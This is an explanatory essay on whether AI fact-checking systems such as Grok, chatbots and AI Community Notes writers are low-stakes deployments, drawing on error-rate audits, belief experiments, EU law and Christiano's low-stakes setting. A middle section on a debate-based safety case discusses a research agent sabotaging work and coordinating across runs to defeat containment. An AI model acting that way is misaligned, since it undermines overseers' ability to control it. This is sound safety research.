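# Are AI systems that judge truth low-stakes deployments?

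## What "low stakes" means for a system that judges truth

A truth-judging system is an AI system whose output tells people whether a claim is true, false or uncertain. A prominent example is Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes two of Grok's mistakes. In March 2026, a video of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station appeared on X with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. When a user asked about the video, Grok confirmed the caption. When another user asked whether a photograph of the same fire was real, Grok repeatedly called it AI-made, although it was real. Full Fact matched the video to footage that the BBC also used and traced the photograph to a street near the station. Grok later posted an apology for misidentifying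 the video.

Whether judging truth is low-stakes work for an AI system depends on what "low stakes" means. A single wrong verdict, meaning a wrong answer on one claim, can look harmless. If the system is wrong about a fire in Glasgow, some people hold one false belief about one building, and the next news bulletin will probably correct them. AI alignment research uses "low stakes" in a technical sense that is stricter than the everyday one, and European law classifies AI systems by yet another test.

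### Misses, false alarms and discernment

The Glasgow fire produced both of the errors that a true-or-false verdict can contain.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | A false claim that the system judges true, or checks and leaves without a warning | Grok confirmed that the Glasgow video showed Tel Aviv |
| False alarm | A true claim that the system judges or labels false | Grok called the real Glasgow photograph AI-made |
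| Discernment | The share of true claims people believe minus the share of false claims they believe | Readers who believe 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones have a discernment of 40 points |

Misses and false alarms are the system's errors, while discernment describes its readers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, call readers' own mistakes "incorrect acceptance" (believing an inaccurate post) and "incorrect rejection" (doubting an accurate one). A miss can lead to incorrect acceptance and a false alarm to incorrect rejection, and either lowers discernment if readers go along with it. Discernment can also stay the same when readers' beliefs change. If warnings make the readers in the table more suspicious of everything, so that they believe 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, their discernment is still 40 points, although they now reject more true claims.

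None of these terms measures how much an error matters, so a tally of errors would count the following two equally. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), an audit by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that during the 2026 football World Cup Grok judged an AI-made video of a dog in a Brazil shirt to be real. That is a miss, and it is hard to name anyone it hurt. In August 2025 users asked Grok about a news photograph of an emaciated girl in Gaza, and Grok answered that the picture came from Yemen and was nearly seven years old. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), reporting for the news agency AFP, whose photographer had taken the picture, write that the answer spread widely and that people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of peddling disinformation.

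### The systems in use

Grok on X is a reply bot. A user tags it under a post, often with the words "is this true?", and it answers publicly in the same thread. The median response time in Wack and Warren's sample from January and February 2026 was 59 seconds. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 by purpose and found that only 17.8% asked for a check on a claim, while 36.6% asked for other information. Still, Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

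General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do the same work in private, where no bystander can object to a bad answer. Full Fact (2026) put questions about circulating claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing its own articles on them. ChatGPT, Grok and two of the Gemini models accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II moon mission. (OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached its model through a developer interface, which differs from what ordinary users see.)

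Google places an AI-written overview above some search results, so a person who only looks up a picture may get a verdict on it without asking whether it is real. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* describes repeated searches for one fake image of a train attack using Google Lens, the company's image search tool. One overview treated the image as a still from a BBC News report. Others described it as a promotional still from a television drama or a scene from a police training exercise.

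An AI note writer is an automated account that may propose Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under some posts on X. X opened the scheme as a pilot on 1 July 2025 and announced that AI-written notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives" (The Week, 2025). According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), anyone who has a verified phone number and email address and is not already in the programme can build such a bot, and X does not see how the bot reaches its conclusions. X's developer rules limit each note to 280 characters and require a link to a source. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that eight of these bots wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

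### How Community Notes decides what to show

A contributor who writes a note classifies the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the scoring program records as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so the program fits a model to the whole table of ratings. The explainer *Community Notes by X* describes each predicted rating as a sum of four terms, which one can write as

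rating ≈ μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i(rater) is how generous a given rater is, and the product at the end measures how well the note's slant fits the rater's. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness score. If raters on one side love a note and raters on the other side hate it, the product term accounts for that pattern and the score stays low. The score rises when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful, because shared slant cannot account for their agreement. The note appears under the post if its score is above a threshold.

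Community Notes displays only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren found that contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked Grok about, and that X showed none of them, because the scoring code bars such notes from display whatever their ratings. Community Notes therefore cannot reassure a reader who wrongly doubts a true post.

The rule also covers less than it seems to, because unapproved drafts can still spread. In October 2025 an AI note writer with the account name "Zesty Walnut Grackle" proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. The footage was current; PolitiFact found similar aerial views in that day's broadcasts by four Boston stations. Raters never approved the note, so the filter worked as intended, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz shared the claim in a post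 that later disappeared from his account. Grok also repeated the error, and BBC Verify traced its answer to the unapproved draft (quoted in The Alaska Current, 2025).

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), gave "low stakes" its technical meaning in 2021. A situation is low-stakes when no small number of a system's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour over a long period counts, where "long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers must therefore be able to correct bad behaviour by retraining before anything irreversible happens. Among other things, this excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training process.

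Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system has learned from what it did, and let T be the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total value to fall short of an ideal system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system stays in use, halving each time the number of decisions quadruples.

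The bound comes from adding up the shortfall at each decision, which is the difference in value between the ideal answer and the system's answer, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards. No single shortfall exceeds ρ. If the system keeps learning from its own recent cases, then by standard results on online learning the total grows with √T instead of T. Those results hold for well-behaved (convex) problems. For neural networks, Christiano offers the bound as a reasonable expectation, not a theorem.

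The relevant quantity is therefore the product ρk, which can be large even when ρ is small. If each verdict counts as one decision, the request count above implies several thousand decisions a day, and a fault that lasts a week affects tens of thousands of verdicts. The ban on corrupted training also poses a problem, because the people whose ratings would expose a bad verdict are often its readers. A verdict that convinces them could corrupt the data that should correct it.

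Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting as a simplification for research. It separates the problem of giving an AI system a good objective from the problem of keeping it reliable in rare, catastrophic cases, and he wanted to work on the objective first. He did not claim that the world is like this, and he did not think the setting was safe. He argued that even if every large change has to happen in many small pieces, things can go badly wrong when people cannot understand the pieces, because the situation can then worsen step by step without a single shock. He described a similar outcome to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, in which the world will "gradually drift off the rails" and people have less and less idea of what is going on. He was talking about far more capable systems than a reply bot, but the same logic applies to a reply bot, because many small decisions can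 add up to a large effect.

### A safety case that tolerates errors

The debate paper explicitly relies on a deployment that can tolerate mistakes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and her co-authors, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the agent by debate: two AI systems argue about an answer, a human (or a simulation of one) judges, and the winner earns the reward. The safety case depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to debate well; an agent that debates well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction below a limit ε during use; and errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

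That last claim is the low-stakes assumption, and Buhl and colleagues design a setting to support it. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. Then they reset the data centre. The setting excludes questions that depend on value judgements. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error and argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. If the agent could coordinate across runs, errors would accumulate and the argument would fail. They concede that the sketch does not hold in high-stakes contexts, and that it is not a strong argument with current techniques.

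The paper adds a term to the bound for errors that persist after training, which matters for any system that judges truth. Random mistakes by human judges should average out in training, but systematic ones, such as a bias that most judges share, will not. If the trained system still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, the shortfall becomes a constant times (ρk√T + ρε′T). Per decision, the learning term ρk/√T shrinks over time, but ρε′ remains despite more use and more retraining of the same kind.

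A reply bot on a social network has almost none of this containment. Its output goes straight to the public, its effects on readers are not reset every 12 hours, and many of the questions concern war and politics, where people's judgement is least neutral. The paper is therefore poor support for the idea that judging truth is low-stakes in itself, because its tolerance for errors depends on those errors being contained.

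### Stakes in European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by purpose. Systems that fall under Annex III are generally high-risk. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarizes its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Fact-checking for the public is not a category of its own.

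Two entries come close to covering systems that judge truth. One covers AI that helps a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" (Springlex, 2024). A tool that helps a court decide whether a photograph is genuine may therefore count as high-risk, while a bot that answers the same question on X does not under this entry. The other covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote.

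The election entry covers a system only if it aims at electoral influence and would "not merely be incidentally capable of it", under the European Commission's draft guidelines. *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses these guidelines for the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD). A chatbot that gives only neutral, factual information about elections is not covered. An application that matches voters with parties is, and on EPD's reading, a general chatbot may be too if it lacks safeguards against answering election questions. A bot that wrongly rates a candidate's claim as false just before a vote would probably not be covered if its maker did not intend to sway anyone. Even a listed system can be exempt under Article 6, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, if it poses no significant risk of harm. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from December 2027.

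People use AI systems for purposes their makers did not intend. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. A truth-judging system can pass the legal test but fail Christiano's, because the legal test depends mainly on what the maker intended the system to do, while Christiano's depends on the cumulative effect of the system's decisions and how fast someone can repair it.

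### The everyday argument in four premises

The everyday view that wrong verdicts do little harm seems to have no published defender who asserts the whole of it. What follows is a reconstruction, in as strong a form as its parts allow:

1. Errors are few.
2. Each error moves belief only a little.
3. Errors are independent of one another and average out.
4. Someone corrects them in time.

When companies answer critics, they come close to saying that their systems make few errors. A Google spokesperson told Full Fact that the fact-checker had tested out-of-date Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them again. A defender can add that many of the errors are about minor things, like the dog in the Brazil shirt.

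The best support for a small effect on belief is the size of the audience. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach few people beyond the user who asked, and that 76.8% of users in their data called on it only once. A single reply to one reader, who has other sources and opinions, should not change that reader's beliefs much. However, they measured reach rather than belief, and their data cover less than three months from the day X introduced the feature.

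Mathematically, independence matters most. Suppose that each verdict pushes a reader's belief off course by a random amount, as often up as down, with a typical size of σ. If the verdicts are independent, the average push over n of them has a typical size of σ/√n, which is σ/100 for 10,000 verdicts. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the typical size of the average can't fall below σ/10, however many verdicts there are. Averaging also does nothing to reduce any individual error, so Aymeric Caron gained nothing from the possibility that another error ran in the opposite direction.

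Some errors do get corrected. Grok apologized over the Glasgow video. CJR describes AI-written notes that overlooked Donald Trump's second term as president, which human raters kept off the site, and several chatbots in Full Fact's trial changed their answers after the charity published its own article. But the premise requires correction "in time", which is harder. A correction that arrives after people have shared a false claim or accused someone of lying repairs only part of the damage.

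These premises correspond to Christiano's terms. A small effect on belief means a small ρ, timely correction means a small k, and the rarity of errors concerns ε′, the errors that remain after training. Independence has no symbol, but it determines what counts as one decision. If a flaw in a model gives 10,000 people the same wrong answer, it is more accurate to treat those verdicts as one large decision than as 10,000 small ones.

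The argument can hold even if some of its premises are weakened. Frequent errors may do little harm on average if they are small and point in different directions, and shared errors may do little harm if someone catches them within minutes. But if errors are both shared and persistent, the total harm grows with the number of people who rely on the system, and it can stay low only if the errors are very rare or have very small effects on belief.

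## How often AI verdicts are wrong

A premise of the everyday argument is that errors are few. In tests from 2026, error rates ranged from about 5% to more than a third, and much of that range comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

### Two bots, one post

*@Grok Is This True?* (2026), by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, is the largest study of such verdicts in everyday use and the source of the 1.5 million checking requests to Grok and Perplexity that Wack and Warren cite. That count is from the fifth version (September 2026). The February 2026 version has 1,671,841, and Indicator reported almost 1.4 million from an early version. In the February version, these requests make up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and are mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats,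 and the reverse holds for Perplexity. Users of both parties are more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false.

These contradictions set a lower limit on the error rate without any human judge. If one bot calls a claim true and the other calls it false, at least one of them is wrong. This happened in 13.6% of the pairs, and each pair has two verdicts, so the average error rate of the two bots is at least 6.8%. The real rate could be much higher, because the comparison doesn't count cases where both bots gave the same wrong verdict.

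Wack and Warren made a similar comparison using 600 of Grok's verdicts from early 2026, split equally among true, false and mixed. They had one of Perplexity's search models judge the same posts. When the Perplexity model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. By the same reasoning, the two systems' average error rate on these clear verdicts is at least about 9%.

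Adding more systems produces more disagreement. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five leading models 1,000 user-submitted claims, and they gave differing verdicts on 63% of them. If each claim has only one right answer, the models' average error rate is at least 12.6%. But models may split between two neighbouring labels without any of them getting the facts wrong.

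### Fact-checkers disagree too

Renault and colleagues tested the bots' accuracy by comparing their ratings with those of human fact-checkers. In the February version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. The fifth version uses 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers hired by the researchers. Wack and Warren cite its result as 57.9% agreement between Grok-3 and the fact-checkers, and 59.3% among the fact-checkers themselves.

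A score of 54.5% does not mean that Grok was wrong 45.5% of the time. Suppose that every claim is simply true or false and that each fact-checker is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 64%, q must be about 0.76, so even a perfect judge would match a fact-checker only 76% of the time. A system that is right with probability a would match a fact-checker with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), so Grok's 54.5% agreement rate implies an accuracy of a little under 60%. The figures from the later version imply an accuracy of about 68% for Grok and 72% for a fact-checker. These estimates are only illustrative, because the same scores would imply somewhat higher accuracy if there were a third label such as "mixed", and fact-checkers who share a bias would agree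 with each other even where they are wrong.

Grok is clearly worse than a fact-checker in the first version but about as good in the second. With 188 posts, sampling error alone is around 3.6 points, so the second version's 1.4-point gap could be chance. Even a real tie would not show that the mistakes are equally serious. Two fact-checkers may agree on every fact but rate a post differently, one "false" and the other "mixed", and that counts as one disagreement, the same as when a bot mistakes a fake photograph for a real one.

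Community Notes provide another standard, with a similar problem. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports a result from the first version of the paper by Renault and colleagues: of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading, the two bots judged 21% to 28% true. But a post can be literally true and still mislead. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts Grok had judged true objected to framing, missing context or side details without disputing the central claim. If the same share applies to the earlier data, the bots contradicted the notes on the central claim for about 13% to 18% of the posts called misleading.

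The February version also found that Grok did better through its API, the interface that software developers use, than as a bot on X. Through the API, Grok's agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other. Timing may explain part of the gap. The bot answers about a minute after someone asks, often while the claim is new. When a researcher sends the same post to the API months later, the model can find news reports and fact-checks that have since been published online. The bot may also run on a faster model, or with instructions that favour short replies.

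Grok's public product did worse than Grok did through the API, so an API test may understate the errors that people see on X. This difference is relevant to OpenAI's objection that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary product.

### Questions about false claims and questions about true events

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on false claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, repeated ten false claims from the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The rate was 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, when individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard tested the same eleven products again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

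This test is small and deliberately hard. NewsGuard (2025) describes its audits as red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. With only ten claims, a single hoax that fools every chatbot adds ten percentage points to the rate. Because every claim is false, the audit measures how often chatbots fail to catch false claims but not how often they reject true ones, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score.

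Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the news. The questions were written on each of 14 days in February 2026 and asked about details in that day's reporting from six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7%. Across all six chatbots, 1,497 of 12,600 answers were wrong, or 11.9%. The audit is the best evidence for the premise that errors are few, but the answer options helped the chatbots. Their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when they had to answer in their own words.

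The researchers then changed one detail in some of the questions about the United States and Canada, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Accuracy fell to 70.0% for Grok 4, 55% for Gemini 3 Pro, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19.0% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but did not always go on to answer correctly, while Grok 4 flagged only 59% but often found the correct facts through its search. People who ask about a false claim may build it into the question without noticing, which helps explain how similar chatbots can do so well in this audit and so badly in NewsGuard's.

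The error rate also depends on whether one counts whole answers or individual statements. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The error rate per statement could still be low. If an answer makes ten independent statements and each has a 4.4% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 36% chance of containing an error. The figure therefore does not mean that a third of all verdicts are wrong, although a voter who relies on a wrong statement gains little from the correct ones around it.

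False alarms remain less studied than missed falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true, so tests that draw on their archives contain few true claims. Among the posts that X users questioned and on which Grok gave a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true, which suggests that users question true posts about as often as false ones.

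### Finding a fact-check and working one out

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce those ratings. It tested the standard models on about 12,000 claims and the more expensive models, which could reason at length or search the web, on about 6,000.

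The measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the scores for six labels. Each label's score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of claims deserving that label that it found. Standard models without outside information scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

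The scores are lower than they would be on a true-or-false test, because a model gets no credit for answering "Half true" when PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly true". An earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite reduced PolitiFact's labels to true and false, and found nearly 70% accuracy for the much older GPT-3.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models short summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which raised macro F1 by 233% on average and brought GPT-4o's score to 0.90. They conclude that the models mainly lack the right information and can reason about it well enough once they have it. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and a model could score well by copying it. When a model received six summaries, they included the one for the claim being checked 98% of the time. GPT-4o with web search could do something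 similar, since it linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

The results show that a model can use a published fact-check, but they provide little evidence of how well it judges claims that nobody has checked yet. The researchers did not test breaking news, where they expect worse results.

### Where the errors concentrate

In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters questioned chatbots before and after each article came out. They tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Grok made 23 of the 33 errors before publication, either alone or along with other systems. Full Fact does not give the number of questions, so these counts do not yield an error rate.

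Claims about a photograph or a video account for 32 of the 39 errors. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok and two Gemini models said a gas explosion in Russia had happened in Belfast. Most of the errors are failures to catch a false claim, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. This could matter a great deal, because a model that cannot open the picture has to rely on the words around it.

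Researchers have found the same weakness in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 conflict and found that Grok was inconsistent and had difficulty with AI-generated media. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

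In Wack and Warren's data, only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8% were about whether a stated claim was true. A defender of the first premise can fairly cite this as evidence that pictures are a small part of the work, but the categories overlap. A user who replies to a video of Glasgow by asking whether Tel Aviv is on fire is asking about an event, but the answer depends on recognising the video.

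New events cause errors in text as well. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after it first appeared, NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also confirmed it. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists later cases in which Grok spread misinformation, including about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news, though he accepts that it may be right more often than wrong over many verdicts.

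Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that language models have no information about what is happening now. Web search can fill that gap only after someone has written something reliable, so the date of a test matters. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims during the month they are spreading, and that repeating an audit later will probably give different results because the chatbots begin to cite new reporting.

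A search tool may also fail to find written evidence about old events. In the Stanford HAI audit, chatbots were 79.3% accurate on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% accurate on questions from the other five services. The chatbots could read Hindi, but their search often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC article was 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Across all languages, 38.8% of errors came from failing to find relevant material and 32.7% from using a different source. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always drew the right answer from it.

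### How far the results apply to newer models

Companies replace their models so often that all of these error rates partly describe older models. All 15 models in the PolitiFact study are out of date, and the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet models in the Stanford audit have successors. Google's complaint about Full Fact's trial applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which account for 11 and 10 of the 33 errors before publication. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for seven, which may be a sign of progress, but Full Fact does not report how often it asked each model.

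None of these tests covers models released in the last months of 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which is among the more recent evidence, is the first report from a project that puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Over ten weeks, staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots had also mostly debunked foreign propaganda in a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

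The other errors in Full Fact's report were mostly less dramatic. Some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A better model may avoid such errors by searching more carefully, but better reasoning alone will not help with a video that nobody has yet traced.

### From an error rate to a yearly number

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong verdicts. Wack and Warren drew a 10% random sample of 47,899 fact-checking requests made to Grok in January and February 2026. This implies a total of about 479,000 requests in 59 days, or 8,100 a day, which is almost 3 million a year at the same pace. The researchers could recover a clear true or false verdict for 64.3% of requests about original posts that were still online. If that share holds for all requests, Grok answers about 1.9 million a year with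 a clear verdict.

| Assumed error rate | Basis for the rate | Wrong verdicts a year | Wrong verdicts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Grok 4 on Stanford HAI's multiple-choice questions | 95,000 | 260 |
| 9% | Lowest average rate that fits the contradictions between Grok and Perplexity | 171,000 | 470 |
| 28% | NewsGuard's January 2026 audit | 533,000 | 1,460 |

The last row is probably too high, because NewsGuard's rate applies only to false claims and about half of the questioned posts may be true. Every row is also too high because it includes jokes. Wack and Warren coded 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question, and leaving those out would cut the totals by about a quarter.

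Other assumptions lower the numbers. The sample includes only requests with one of four English phrases, such as "is this true", while Mantzarlis estimates that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a check each day. The calculation also leaves out mixed answers, which Grok gave on 20% of the posts it answered. Perplexity's model rated 100 of 167 such posts accurate, so some of these answers may have cast doubt on a true claim.

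A single error rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. The rate may be well below average on a quiet day, when most questions are about well-documented matters, but far above it in the first hours of a war or an attack, because many people ask about the same few videos before anyone has established what they show.

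## How a verdict changes what a reader believes

The second premise of the everyday argument is that each error changes a reader's belief only a little. Researchers can test this by showing a verdict to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups believe. An experiment with a 2023 model found no benefit from AI verdicts, while experiments with newer systems found clear gains. A system can help readers on average even if its wrong verdicts mislead them badly.

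### A 2023 model and 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, recruited 2,159 Americans and showed all of them the same 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Each group had four conditions:

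- a control condition with headlines alone;
- a "forced" condition with ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline;
- an "optional" condition with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check;
- a condition with fact-checks written by people.

On a single day in January 2023, the researchers had given ChatGPT, then running on a version of GPT-3.5, each headline and asked whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. It never called a false headline true, so the only false headlines in the experiment without a clear warning were the two it was unsure about.

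Discernment was 4.50 points lower in the forced condition than in the control condition. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.61 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 10.04 points to a gain of 0.90. The data therefore fit anything from no effect to a substantial loss, but a gain of more than one point is unlikely. Discernment hardly changed in the optional condition, while the human fact-checks raised it by 18.06 points.

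The gap between ChatGPT and the human fact-checks has several possible causes besides who wrote them. The human checks were always right, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 21 of 40 headlines. The human checks also described each publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, which ChatGPT's answers did not do systematically. The researchers also added the human condition a year later, at reviewers' request. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing an accurate fact-checker with an inaccurate one than to comparing people with machines.

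DeVerna told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the tested version of ChatGPT was "now outdated". In most conditions, the researchers also excluded more than half of the participants for failing an attention check, so those who remained probably read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed.

### Where the lost discernment came from

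DeVerna and his co-authors then compared the forced and control conditions separately for each kind of verdict. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Belief in the other headlines did not change significantly.

Discernment falls when belief in false headlines rises, and each change counts in proportion to the share of true or false headlines it affects:

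0.20 × (−12.75) − 0.10 × 9.12 = −2.55 − 0.91 = −3.46

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Share of true or false headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 20% of true | −12.75 | −2.55 |
| False | Unsure | 10% of false | +9.12 | −0.91 |
| All others | True or unsure (true headlines), false (false headlines) | 80% of true, 90% of false | Not significant | −1.04 |
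| Total | | | | −4.50 |

The two harmful groups contain only six of the 40 headlines but account for about three-quarters of the observed loss. However, the breakdown was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted these effects in advance, and the overall loss may itself be due to chance. Because one group has four headlines and the other has two, a single unusual headline could also strongly affect the result.

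A fall of 12.75 points means that a false alarm left a true headline with about one fewer believer for every eight people who saw it. The effect on any one reader is modest, since they will most likely believe the same thing as before, but the effect on a news story is larger because an eighth of its audience may stop believing it.

ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did little good, and the results for human fact-checks help explain why. Human fact-checks also left belief in false headlines largely unchanged, and they helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.63 points. In this experiment, a fact-checker could help mainly by confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of 20.

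### Accurate systems help on average

The survey experiment in Renault and colleagues' study of Grok and Perplexity had a more favourable result. Among 1,592 American participants, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect around the 2024 US presidential election. In its experiment with 1,265 participants, a language model with safeguards for retrieving accurate information moved people's beliefs towards the truth.

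These averages combine the effects of right and wrong verdicts, which *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports separately. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One version drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and both had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Depending on the version and the experiment, the chatbot correctly judged 80% to 91% of the true headlines and 85% to 91% of the false ones.

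When the chatbot was right, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. When it was wrong, trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, and trust in false headlines rose by 0.45 and 0.27.

These numbers show how accurate a system has to be before it helps. Suppose that a right verdict improves trust by G, a wrong one worsens it by L, and the system is right with probability p. Its average effect is beneficial if

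pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

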